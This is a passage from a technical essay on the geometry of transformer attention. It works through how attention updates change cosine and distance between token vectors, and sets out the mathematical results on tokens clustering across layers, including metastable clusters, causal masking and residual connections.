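With many tokens, the sharpness of attention determines how far the two measures diverge. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, solved the case in which all n tokens have the same length, every pair has the same cosine ρ, and M is the identity. They set the inverse temperature to γ log n and let n grow. Take ρ = 0.5 and vectors of length 1, so that every pair starts at a distance of 1:

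- If γ is below 2, each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. The cosine rises to 0.8 and the distance stays at 1.
- At γ = 2, each token gives half its attention to itself. The cosine rises to 0.64 and the distance to 1.5.
- If γ is above 2, each token attends almost only to itself. The cosine stays at 0.5 and the distance doubles.

The cosines come from their theorem and the distances from the difference formula. They call attention "contractive" when it reduces the angle between tokens, and by that definition the diffuse case contracts most. The straight-line distance between the tokens does not decrease in any of the three cases.

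### When both tokens receive the same addition

If the earlier vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both receive (1, 1), they become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The distance between them is still 1.41, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. If both receive (10, 10) instead, the distance is again 1.41 and the cosine is 0.995. Adding the same vector to both tokens can also turn them away from each other. For example, adding (−0.5, −0.5) produces (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1.

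Something close to this happens with attention sinks, because many tokens attend mostly to the same one. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, examined a head in layer 3 of Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium on a prompt with two sinks. When they coloured each token by its position along the strongest directions of the attention output, tokens that had attended to the same sink had similar colours. This grouping was still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The difference formula predicts the grouping because tokens that attend to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. The head therefore leaves the gaps within each group almost unchanged and shifts the two groups relative to each other by M applied to the difference between the sinks. The colours don't measure the distance between the groups.

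They also built a small model in which the mechanism can be worked out exactly. The model averages the numbers that come after a separator. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the tokens after the separator attend almost entirely to it. The head adds a large constant to their second entry, which they call a tag, and the next layer uses the tag to find the numbers it should average. Suppose the tag brings the second entry to 100. The numbers 3 and −3 start as (3, −1) and (−3, −1), with a cosine of −0.8, and end as (3, 100) and (−3, 100), with a cosine of 0.998. The distance between them stays at 6, as it must, because the next layer could not average the numbers correctly if the first had moved them together. Measured by cosine, the tokens have almost completely collapsed, but they keep all the information the task needs.

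Most pairs of tokens share only some of the terms that attention adds to them. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for an untrained head that averages evenly over the last 64 tokens. Neighbouring tokens share 63 of their 64 terms. If the terms are unrelated and of similar size, the vectors added to two tokens d positions apart have a cosine of 1 − d/64, which is 0.98 for neighbours and 0.5 at a distance of 32. If the head averages over everything before the token, the vectors added at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99 per cent of their terms and have a cosine of about 0.995. In both cases, the similarity depends on position and not on the words.

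### Moving content without moving vectors together

A model has thousands of dimensions, so a head can put what it copies where neither token had anything before. Give the two example tokens two spare dimensions:

x_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)

x_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)

Let M copy the first entry into the third and the second into the fourth, and let each token attend only to the other. Then

x_1' = (1, 0, 0, 1)

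x_2' = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The cosine is still 0 and the distance has risen from 1.41 to 2, so the tokens are no closer by either measure, even though each vector now contains a full copy of the other token. A later head can recover that copy from the last two entries alone.

Softmax never gives one token all the weight, and trained heads often don't come close. In the small model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues, even a head that favours the preceding token gives it only around 60 per cent of its attention. With the weights from before, 0.6 to self and 0.4 to the other, the vectors become (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4, 0.6). Their cosine is then 0.32, because each token has received a mixture of the same two components. The distance has hardly changed, at 1.44.

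When both tokens attend to a third, x_3 = (0, 0, 1, 0), which M copies into the fourth dimension, they become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Their distance is still 1.41 and their cosine is 0.5. Receiving the same information has made them more alike in direction, but it has not moved them closer to x_3. Each is now 1.73 from the old x_3, up from 1.41, and still at a right angle to it.

Attention therefore always moves information between tokens, unless M maps the attended vectors to zero, but it moves the tokens' vectors closer together only for some combinations of weights and M.

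There is evidence that trained heads use small, separate parts of the space in this way. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that some heads pass signals to heads in later layers through subspaces of one or two dimensions. The researchers found these subspaces in the weights and used them to change the model's behaviour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that an earlier head can influence a later one when the subspace it writes to aligns with one the later head reads from. Such a signal may barely change a measure of the whole vector, such as cosine. If two tokens at right angles, each of length 1, both receive the same signal of length 0.1 in a dimension neither used before, their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.01. A later head whose keys depend only on that dimension would give the two tokens identical keys.

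### Is attention a pull?

Introductions to transformers often describe attention as a force that draws a word toward its context. Cohere's *The Attention Mechanism*, a tutorial from a company that builds language models, has the plainest version. It places "river" at (0, 5) and "bank" at (6, 6), and moves "bank" 10 per cent of the way to "river":

0.9 (6, 6) + 0.1 (0, 5) = (5.4, 5.9)

The distance between the words falls from 6.08 to 5.47. *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) describes the step more formally as forming a soft cluster around each token and moving the token's vector to the cluster's centre. Singh includes the learned matrices as filters applied before and after. The simple version leaves them out and depends on four assumptions, discussed below.

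A transformer adds the attention average to the old vector rather than replacing the vector with it. With the same weights and the same M (the identity), "bank" moves to (6, 6) + (5.4, 5.9) = (11.4, 11.9). Its distance from the old "river" more than doubles, to 13.3, while the angle between them narrows slightly, from 45 to 43.8 degrees. The new vector is exactly twice the point that lies 5 per cent of the way from "bank" to "river". Replacing the old vector with the average would turn "bank" toward "river" about twice as much and bring the two closer together.

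For an attended word to pass on its own vector, M would have to be close to a multiple of the identity. McCormick compared what each head in GPT-2 small passes on with the vectors in the model's vocabulary, using the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run". In one first-layer head, tokens attended strongly to themselves, but what they received did not recognisably resemble the words. Several later heads passed on a vector close to the attended word's own, though no token in that sentence gave much attention to the clearest matches. The comparison detects only resemblance to word meanings, and one sentence is a small sample.

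In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of 12 heads as significantly copying, because the matrix they examined for each head had mostly positive eigenvalues. That matrix includes the embedding and the final prediction step, so "copying" here means that attending to "Ralph" makes "Ralph" more likely as the next word. A head can do that by adding the direction that predicts "Ralph", which need not be the direction of the embedding of "Ralph". When they compared the embedding directions with the prediction directions, they found dimensions that only one of the two sets used.

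*Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), a widely used visual explanation, describes a head that adds a vector computed from "fluffy" to "creature" in the phrase "a fluffy blue creature". The update moves "creature" to a region that represents fluffy creatures, but the explanation doesn't require that region to be near "fluffy".

How far a token moves depends on the length of a_ij M x_j, not on the attention weight a_ij alone, and heads often give high weights to tokens whose value vectors are short. *Contribution Weights* (2026) splits each token's contribution into its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector and how well that vector aligns. In Llama 3.1 8B, over 32 sequences of 128 tokens, the weight had a correlation of −0.29 with the length and 0.15 with the alignment, all on a logarithmic scale. Larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors,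 so a plot of attention weights is a poor guide to which tokens moved.

An attention layer updates the attended token as well as the token attending to it, even under a causal mask. If x_1 = (1, 0) comes first, it can attend only to itself, while x_2 = (0, 1) might give 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to x_1. With M as the identity, the new vectors are (2, 0) and (0.4, 1.6). The second token has turned toward the first, raising their cosine from 0 to 0.24, but the distance between them has grown from 1.41 to 2.26. Some of this growth comes from the first token, which moved away by adding a copy of itself. The distance from the new x_2 to the old x_1 is 1.71.

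When M roughly preserves direction, an attention update turns a token's representation toward its context. The update also brings the two closer together only under further conditions.

### Several heads at once

One way to get a literal pull is to combine two heads. Let one head have M as the identity and weights of 0.4 to self and 0.6 to the other token, and let a second have M as minus the identity and weights of 0.6 to self and 0.4 to the other. Their additions to x_1 = (1, 0) come to −0.2 x_1 + 0.2 x_2, so

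x_1' = 0.8 x_1 + 0.2 x_2 = (0.8, 0.2)

and x_2' is (0.2, 0.8). The distance falls to 0.85 and the cosine rises to 0.47. This is the average in the tutorial, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and it works because the second head removes part of each token's old vector while the first adds part of the other's. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information could play the second role.

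In a full layer, the difference formula gains a sum over heads:

x_i' − x_j' = (x_i − x_j) + Σ_h M_h Σ_k (a^h_ik − a^h_jk) x_k

where h runs over the heads. The corrections add up as vectors, so two heads can cancel each other or reinforce each other. For two tokens to keep their distance for certain, they now have to attend identically in every head.

Heads that write to separate subspaces can bring two tokens closer in one subspace and move them apart in another. Suppose the difference between two token vectors is (1, −1, 0, 0). One head halves the first two entries, and another adds 1 and −1 to the last two, which gives (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1). The total distance rises from 1.41 to 1.58, although the distance in the first two dimensions halves. A later head that reads only those dimensions would get more similar inputs from the two tokens, while one that reads only the last two would get different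 inputs where they were previously identical. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads "can easily avoid significant interaction", so both changes can persist.

### What normalisation changes

Post-LN rescaling makes the distance between two tokens depend only on the angle between them, so the two measures no longer disagree. The numbers here use rescaling to length 1 and leave out the subtraction of the mean. With M as the identity, the vectors (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6) shrink to length 1, and the distance between them becomes 1.03, down from the original 1.41. With M as minus the identity, the distance becomes 2. Rescaling therefore reverses both effects on distance. The identity now brings the tokens together, and its negative moves them as far apart as two vectors of length 1 can be. Repeated attention gathers tokens into clusters in this setting, where rescaling follows each update.

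In a Pre-LN model, the raw distance of 1.70 persists in the stream, but the next head receives the normalised copies, which are 1.03 apart. Later updates also have less effect as the stream grows. If the same head acts on (10, 0) and (0, 10), the normalised copies are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the head adds the same vectors and the stream becomes (10.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 10.6). The cosine rises only to 0.08, compared with 0.47 when the vectors had length 1. The same attention pattern and the same M can therefore turn tokens much less in late layers than in early ones.

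Rescaling a whole vector doesn't change its angles to other vectors, but the learned rescaling that usually follows does, because it multiplies each dimension by its own factor. Molina describes the result as a sphere stretched into an ellipsoid, with its centre shifted if there is also a learned offset. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 because they share a large first entry. If the learned factors are 0.5 for the first dimension and 1 for the second, the vectors become (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), and their cosine drops to 0.38 before attention is applied.

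Dawes and colleagues measured this in models they trained, which had about 350 million parameters and alternated layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens with layers that attend to everything before. On average, normalisation with its learned factors lowered the cosine between tokens 4,096 positions apart and widened the margin by which neighbouring tokens were more similar than distant ones. They suggest that the factors shrink the part that all tokens share more than the part that varies, as in the example with (3, 1) and (3, −1). Adding the attention output back to the stream raised the cosine between distant tokens and narrowed the margin, compared with the attention output alone.

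## Why repeated attention gathers tokens into clusters, and then into one

A single attention update can move two tokens closer together or further apart. Over many updates, the tokens end up pointing in the same direction if each layer only averages, or if M is the identity and every vector keeps length 1. Mathematicians have proved this for several versions of the problem, and for some of them they can calculate how long it takes. The proofs leave out much of what a real transformer does, so their conclusions may not hold for one.

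### Averaging with nothing else in the layer

The simplest version has no residual connection. Each layer replaces a token's vector with the attention output, Σ_j a_ij M x_j, instead of adding the output to it. Take two tokens, let M be the identity, and let the scores be plain dot products. The gap between the tokens after one layer is

x_1' − x_2' = (a_11 − a_21)(x_1 − x_2)

where a_11 is the share of attention that token 1 gives itself and a_21 is the share that token 2 gives token 1. When the two vectors are close, their queries and keys are close too, so these shares hardly differ. For plain dot products, a_11 − a_21 is never more than a quarter of the squared gap, which means that the new gap is at most a quarter of the cube of the old one. A gap of 1 falls to at most 0.25, then 0.004, then 0.000000015.

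Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound of this kind for any number of tokens and for learned matrices. Let r_0 measure how far the token vectors deviate from the single vector that fits them all best, and let r_L be the same measure after L layers. With H heads in each layer,

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L), where c = 4BH / √d_h

B limits the size of the weights. In every head of every layer, the norm of the query-key matrix times the norm of M must be at most B. Dong and colleagues write β for this limit, but it isn't the inverse temperature. The power 3^L makes the collapse doubly exponential in depth, because each extra layer cubes the deviations.

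For one layer the bound is r_1 ≤ c r_0³, so it guarantees shrinkage only if r_0 is below 1/√c. With c = 0.25 and r_0 = 1, it gives the same sequence as the two-token example. With r_0 = 3, it allows r_1 to be as large as 6.75, so it doesn't guarantee shrinkage. Dong and colleagues found collapse well outside the guaranteed range. When they removed the residual connections and feed-forward layers from three standard models, the tokens quickly became almost identical, both before and after training.

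Extra heads don't prevent this collapse. The stack's output is a sum over all the routes that pass through one head per layer, and a 6-layer model with 12 heads per layer has about 3 million such routes. But each route is a series of averaging steps whose output collapses doubly exponentially with depth, while the number of routes grows only exponentially. A residual connection adds routes that skip layers, including one that skips every layer and carries the original vectors to the end, so the theorem doesn't cover real transformers.

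A causal mask slows the collapse. Dussolle and Liò (2025), in *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?*, note that the cubic argument fails when tokens can attend to different sets of tokens. In the two-token example, a masked first token attends only to itself and never moves, so each layer multiplies the gap by a_22, the share of attention the second token gives itself. That share approaches one half as the tokens become alike, so the gap eventually halves at each layer instead of being cubed. Dussolle and Liò proved exponential collapse for masked attention in general, if the weights and token vectors stay bounded. Their proof also covers a generalised attention that scores groups of three or more tokens instead of pairs.

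### Tokens as points on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, restored the residual connection and treated the tokens as moving particles. Normalisation rescales every vector to length 1 after each layer, so each token is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The model has one head and no feed-forward part. Queries, keys and values are the token vectors themselves, so M is the identity. If each layer adds a small multiple h of the attention output, then h times the number of layers acts as a time t, and the steps merge into continuous motion:

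dx_i/dt = P_i Σ_j a_ij x_j

The weights a_ij are the softmax of the scores β x_i · x_j. P_i removes the part of the attention output that lies along x_i, since that part changes only the length of the vector and normalisation would undo it. The rest turns x_i toward the weighted average of all the tokens.

The learned factors in normalisation can stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, but the sphere is still a reasonable approximation for at least one trained model. In ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer, these factors have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the shape is almost round.

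The proof that tokens gather relies on a quantity called the interaction energy. Up to a constant factor, it is

E = Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i · x_j)

Each pair of tokens contributes more to E when the angle between them is smaller. For two tokens and β = 1, E is 6.2 if they point in opposite directions, 7.4 if they are at a right angle and 10.9 if they coincide. As the tokens follow the equation of motion, E increases at a rate proportional to Σ_i Z_i ‖dx_i/dt‖², where Z_i is the denominator of the softmax for token i. This sum is positive unless every token has stopped.

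Since E never falls and can't exceed its value for a single cluster, the tokens can't circle around for ever and have to settle into an arrangement in which nothing moves. Other such arrangements exist besides the single cluster, for example two groups at opposite poles, but they are unstable. In three or more dimensions, the set of starting positions that lead to one of them has zero volume, so almost every start ends with all the tokens at one point, for any β of 0 or more. Rigollet traces the argument to work on synchronisation by Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves in 2017. A separate proof from 2025 covers two dimensions.

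The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but one is known when all the tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction w has a positive dot product with every x_i. Every weighted average of the tokens then also has a positive dot product with w, so the tokens stay in that hemisphere, and each token's distance from the final point is at most C e^(−λt) for some positive C and λ.

The hemisphere condition is easy to satisfy. Random vectors meet it with probability 1 when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, so with 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,096 random vectors will share a hemisphere. Tokens also share a hemisphere if every pair has a positive cosine, as in a narrow cone. But exponential convergence can still be extremely slow, because its rate λ depends on n, β and the starting positions, and is exponentially small in β when attention is sharp.

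### The rate when all angles are equal

Rigollet works through a case that gives exact rates. Suppose that every pair of tokens has the same cosine ρ, which is 0 or more. By symmetry the cosines stay equal as the tokens move, and one equation describes the whole system:

dρ/dt = 2b (1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here b is the weight that each token gives to any one of the others, e^(βρ) / (e^β + (n − 1) e^(βρ)). The factor 1 − ρ slows the motion as the tokens approach full alignment. The motion also starts slowly, because of the last factor. At ρ = 0, all tokens are at right angles, so when token i turns toward token k, it gets no closer in direction to any other token. Once ρ is positive, turning toward one token also turns token i partly toward the others, so the n − 1 pulls reinforce each other.

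For 32 tokens, the cosine rises at these rates per unit of time:

| Shared cosine ρ | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.00009 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At β = 1, the equation, started from ρ = 0, gives a cosine of 0.5 after about 1.8 units of time and 0.999 after about 5.3. At β = 10, each token initially gives nearly all its attention to itself, so the cosine takes about 440 units to reach 0.5. Near ρ = 1, the value of β hardly matters because the scores are almost equal, and 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) for any β, although Pre-LN makes this last stage much slower.

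Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this case approximates them well. In Rigollet's simulations with 32 random tokens, the boundary of the region of t and β where the tokens had merged matched the prediction better as the dimension rose from 8 to 1,024.

### Long texts

When every pair of distinct tokens has cosine similarity ρ, a token's softmax term for itself is e^β, and its terms for the other tokens add up to about n e^(βρ). If β stays fixed as n grows, that sum becomes much larger than e^β, and the layer averages nearly all the tokens with nearly equal weights. The tokens therefore collapse faster in longer texts.

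The two terms stay comparable only if β grows with log n. If β = γ log n, the token's own term is n^γ and the others add up to about n^(1 + γρ). These are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, this threshold is γ = 2, or a β of about 14 for a thousand tokens and 28 for a million.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the cosine between tokens after the full update as 0.8 below this threshold, 0.64 at it and 0.5 above it. The attention output alone, before the layer adds it to the old vectors, has a cosine between tokens of 1 if γ is below 2, 0.8 if γ is exactly 2, and 0.5 if γ is above 2. When γ is exactly 2, half of each output comes from the token itself and half from the average of the others. If all tokens have cosine ρ with each other, two outputs have a dot product of ρ and each has a squared length of (1 + 3ρ)/4, so their cosine is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), which is 0.8 for ρ = 0.5.

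The threshold also rises as the tokens align. If a stack without residual connections starts with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 2, the first layer raises the cosine to 0.8, where the threshold is 5. Since γ is now far too small, the next layer raises the cosine to 1. A scale that suits the first layer can be too small for the second, unless residual connections slow the change. Rigollet notes that several long-context systems, including Qwen, use attention scales that grow with log n.

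### Groups form quickly and merge slowly

Real tokens don't start at equal angles, and sharp attention exaggerates the differences. With β = 20, a token that has a cosine of 0.9 with one neighbour and 0.5 with another gives the first about 3,000 times as much weight. So tokens cluster with nearby tokens long before they all merge. These clusters are metastable, meaning they last a very long time but not forever.

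The 2023 paper conjectured this from simulations, and Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved it for tokens that begin in separate groups. Each token must have a cosine of at least 1 − ε with the centre of its group, and α is the highest cosine allowed between tokens of different groups. If ε is small, α is well below 1 and β is large enough, there are two times T_1 and T_2 with

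T_1 ≤ 2n e^(8εβ) + e n λ β²/(β − 1)

T_2 ≥ (ε/n) e^((1 − α)β)

Between T_1 and T_2, the squared distance between any two tokens of the same group is at most 2e^(−λβ), where λ is a positive constant that must be somewhat less than 1 − α. No token leaves its group before T_2.

For ten tokens with ε = 0.01, α = 0.2, β = 40 and λ = 0.5, these bounds put T_1 below about 1,050 and T_2 above about 80 billion. By T_1, tokens in the same group are within about 0.00006 of one another.

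The gap between the two times comes from the softmax. Inside a group, all scores are nearly equal, so the tokens pull on each other at full strength. A token in another group, at cosine α, has a weight only e^(−(1 − α)β) times as large. With β = 10 and groups at right angles, that factor is about 0.00005. The groups still attract each other, but so weakly that they move together very slowly.

Rigollet summarises both T_1 and log T_2 as being of order β. The bound on T_1 supports the first estimate only if the starting groups are already tight, with ε of order 1/β, since otherwise the term e^(8εβ) dominates. Geshkovski and colleagues think their bound on T_1 is too pessimistic. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle, β = 4 and random starting positions, two groups had formed by about t = 9 and were still separate at about t = 356.

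If one layer counts as one unit of time, a transformer with a hundred layers would stop between those two values. The single cluster would then form only in a network far deeper than any in use, so the groups would be the more relevant prediction.

After T_2, the clusters merge in pairs, starting with the two that are closest. A pair with cosine c moves on a time scale of e^(β(1 − c)). If three clusters have cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 between them and β = 20, the time scale is about 22,000 for the closest pair and 9 million for the next, so effectively only the closest pair moves. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi proved this in the limit of large β, where the two closest clusters travel along the shortest arc between them while all the others stand still. After they merge, the process repeats with whichever two clusters are now closest. The energy E stays almost constant between mergers and jumps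 at each one, so a plot of it over time looks like a staircase.

The particle equation is closely related to mean-shift clustering, a statistical method that places a bell-shaped bump on every data point, adds the bumps into a density and moves each point uphill. A variant called blurring mean shift recomputes the density after every move. On a sphere, a bump of width 1/√β centered at x_j has a height at x proportional to exp(β x · x_j), which is the attention weight before softmax normalization. Apart from a constant factor, the attention update is the gradient of the logarithm of the density, so tokens collect around the peaks. On a line, the expected number of peaks for many random tokens grows roughly like √(β log β), so sharper attention (larger β) produces more and smaller groups.

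In this model, the tokens that attention groups together are related in the sense that their vectors already pointed in nearly the same direction. The width 1/√β determines how close the directions must be, and at β = 100 it corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees.

### Many tokens in many dimensions

The theorem that all tokens end in one cluster applies to a fixed number of tokens and unlimited time. The outcome can change if the number of tokens grows without limit. Rigollet mentions a distribution of infinitely many tokens on a circle that settles into several permanent clusters when β is large.

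Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, let the dimension d grow with the number of tokens N. They keep vectors at length √d and divide dot products by √d, as in a standard transformer, so the effective sharpness on the unit sphere is β√d instead of β. Tokens in their model don't attend to themselves. Small clusters last for a time proportional to exp(β√N Δ)/N, where Δ is 1 minus the highest cosine between clusters. For N = 1,024, β = 0.5 and clusters at right angles, the formula gives roughly 29,000 layers. In simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the merging times followed this formula.

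The lifetime of the clusters grows to infinity with the number of tokens N, so whether they merge depends on which limit is taken first. Any finite set of tokens eventually merges if time goes to infinity first, but the clusters are permanent if N does.

Clusters that would persist once formed don't always form. Gao and colleagues started from random vectors and ran the model for N steps at different values of β. At small β, all tokens aligned. Above a threshold, one large cluster formed alongside many small ones, and at still higher β only small clusters formed. They also started from a single cluster and gave each token a random push. Small pushes faded, but the cluster broke into many small ones once β times the square of the size of the push was large enough.

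### When tokens can attend only to earlier ones

The energy argument doesn't apply with a causal mask, because attraction between two tokens is no longer mutual. But the mask also makes the problem easier to solve, one token at a time. The first token attends only to itself, and with M as the identity its own vector can't change its direction, so it stays where it started. The second token is pulled only by the first and moves to it. The third is pulled by the first two, which end up in the same place, so it moves there too, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

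Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that, when M is the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's position from almost every starting arrangement. This holds for any query and key matrices, though they affect how long the collapse takes and which groups form along the way.

Long-lived clusters also form in this masked model. In a simulation with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, seven clusters had formed by t = 150 and barely moved until at least t = 500. Their centres tended to be tokens that started far from every earlier token, at a distance of a few times 1/√β. Earlier tokens pull on such a token only weakly, while many later ones land nearby and join it. Karagodin and colleagues compare this to a parking problem that Alfréd Rényi studied in 1958, in which cars arrive one after another and each parks only if it doesn't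 overlap an earlier car.

They proved that these centres stay nearly still for a long time, and that tokens would converge to them if they were held exactly still. They couldn't prove that tokens arrive before the real centres drift away, so the evidence for long-lived clusters in the masked model comes partly from simulation.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of these particle theorems assume one head with identity matrices, or at least symmetric ones that match each other. They also assume the same weights in every layer, steps small enough to treat depth as continuous, and no feed-forward part. Results from 2026 drop some of these conditions.

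If the query-key product and M are the same symmetric matrix, the energy still rises. Kuehn and Yoon (2026) showed in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* that the tokens may then align or split into two opposite groups, depending on the matrix's eigenvalues.

Before training, each layer has its own random matrices. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) models this by drawing a new random value matrix M for every layer while keeping the queries and keys fixed. It proves that two tokens can only end up at one shared point or at two opposite points. When M is the identity, the tokens end up opposite with probability zero, because the slightest disturbance brings them together. With random M, opposite points can be stable. If x_2 = −x_1, the two attention averages are also opposite, and any matrix maps opposite vectors to opposite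 vectors, so the tokens stay opposite. Whether this outcome has a positive probability depends on β and the dimension. Opposite groups also persisted in simulations with more than two tokens, but this has not been proved.

In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) drew new random query, key and value matrices for every head and layer. The random contributions of different heads partly cancel, so their effect depends on the number of heads as well as on depth and the size of each step. Even when each head's average effect is zero, these contributions can drive the tokens together if they accumulate over enough layers. The strength of this effect depends on dimension, text length and β. Koubbi and colleagues argue that this supports shared weights as an approximation to deep trained transformers, but their proof needs independent weights in different layers, a condition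 that holds only at the start of training.

**Feed-forward layers.** Tokens can also cluster without attention. In *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing*, Shalova (2026) applied the same random linear layers to many points on a sphere, without letting the points influence one another. The points first gathered at two opposite positions. A random bias, a vector that a layer adds to every token, then broke this symmetry, and all the points ended at a single position. The second stage is much slower when the bias is small. For example, in 100 dimensions, with a bias one hundredth the size of the weights, its rate is about a hundredth of the first stage's. Clusters in a deep network therefore don't by themselves show that attention gathered the tokens, since shared layers may have done it alone.

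Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, combined attention with the feed-forward part. They worked with infinitely many tokens and restricted the feed-forward weights so that an energy still exists. If M is the identity, the energy is highest when all the tokens are at one point, and the feed-forward part determines where that point is.

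Adding feed-forward layers can produce clusters where attention alone would produce none. When M is minus the identity, attention alone would spread the tokens evenly over the sphere. With a feed-forward part, for almost all weights, the tokens in any stationary arrangement sit at separate points instead of spreading continuously. There is also a proven limit on how concentrated the stable arrangements can be. On the circle, for large β, no cluster narrower than 1/(2√β) can contain more than about 57 per cent of the tokens, so they cannot collapse to one point.

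**Asymmetric weights.** Training doesn't make the query-key product symmetric or equal to M. Without that condition there may be no energy, and the tokens need not settle at all. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, studied three tokens on an ellipse, which a change of coordinates turns into a circle. If M has complex eigenvalues, three aligned tokens rotate together for ever. For example,

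M = [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

has eigenvalues 1 ± i, and the aligned tokens complete a lap every 2π units of time. Whether they stay aligned depends on the sum of the diagonal entries of M. Here it is positive, so a small deviation between the tokens shrinks by a factor of about 500 on each lap. With −1 in both diagonal positions, it would grow by the same factor. These results hold for any queries, keys and β.

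Other choices of the matrices gave repeating orbits in which the tokens weren't aligned, and strong numerical evidence of chaos, where tiny differences in the starting positions grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. Mireles James then used several masked heads to link small systems of this kind into larger ones with up to 60 tokens. Of the 40 growth rates computed for small disturbances, 26 were above 0.01 per unit of time. He chose these matrices to produce complicated motion, so the experiments show that attention without symmetry can behave this way, but not how often it does with trained weights. A disturbance that grows at 0.01 per unit of time takes about 70 units to double, which is most of the depth of a large model if each layer counts as one unit.

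## What keeps token vectors apart

Most of the clustering theorems leave out the learned value-output maps, Pre-LN normalisation and feed-forward layers of trained models. Any of these can keep token vectors apart, although some only delay the collapse.

### The residual connection and the value-output map

Dovonon and colleagues studied a stack whose layers all share the same attention weights and M, with a residual connection but no normalisation or feed-forward part. Each layer therefore applies the same linear step, so the eigenvalues of the attention matrix and M determine the outcome. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor.

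The eigenvectors of M are directions in the space of token vectors. The attention weights a_ij form a second matrix, A, with one row per token. Its eigenvectors have one number per token, so each describes a pattern across the text, such as an equal amount in every token, or plus in one token and minus in another. Each layer multiplies the part of the token vectors with a given pattern and direction by

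1 + λ_M λ_A

where λ_M is the eigenvalue for the direction and λ_A the eigenvalue for the pattern. The 1 comes from the residual connection.

The pattern with an equal amount in every token has λ_A = 1 because each token's attention weights sum to 1. The other eigenvalues of A are smaller in absolute value if every token attends at least slightly to every other. For the two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the eigenvalues are 1 for their sum and 0.2 for their difference. With M = αI, the growth factors are 1 + α and 1 + 0.2α, as in the earlier table.

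After many layers, the part with the largest factor, ignoring signs, is much larger than the rest. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the largest factor has λ_A = 1, all tokens end up with the same vector, up to a vanishing relative error. The deviation ratio goes to 0, and the mean cosine and effective rank go to 1.
- If the largest factor has the smallest λ_A, all tokens end up on one line through the origin, with some pointing one way and some the other. The effective rank goes to 1, but the mean cosine does not.
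- If several factors tie for largest, the tokens need not align. They can also keep more than one direction, if both eigenvalues involved have at least two independent eigenvectors. Trained weights are unlikely to produce exact ties.

In the two-token example with α = 1, ten layers multiply the sum by 1,024 and the difference by 6.2, and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.9999. With α = −0.5, they multiply the sum by 0.001 and the difference by 0.35. The tokens end up closer together than they started, but their cosine falls to −0.99998.

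Without the residual connection, the factors are λ_M λ_A. The largest always has λ_A = 1, so the tokens collapse whatever M is. The residual connection prevents collapse only for some M. If all eigenvalues of M lie between −1 and 0, the shared part of the tokens shrinks fastest and their differences survive. If all are positive, the shared part grows fastest and the tokens collapse. The tokens also collapse when M has eigenvalues of both signs, even if only one is positive, provided all eigenvalues of A are positive.

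Trained models usually have eigenvalues of both signs. Dovonon and colleagues found that those of M were spread evenly around zero in language models and tended to be negative in vision models. So if a language model repeated one of its layers indefinitely, its tokens would probably collapse. But a real model has few layers, and the factors are often close together. With λ_M = 0.1 and λ_A values of 1 and 0.2, the factors are 1.1 and 1.02, and after 12 layers the shared part has grown only 2.5 times as much as the differences. Real layers also have different matrices, so a direction that one layer amplifies may shrink in the next.

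The proof also assumes that the eigenvalues of A are real, which is true when the query-key product is symmetric but not for every attention matrix.

### Measurements in vision models and a small BERT

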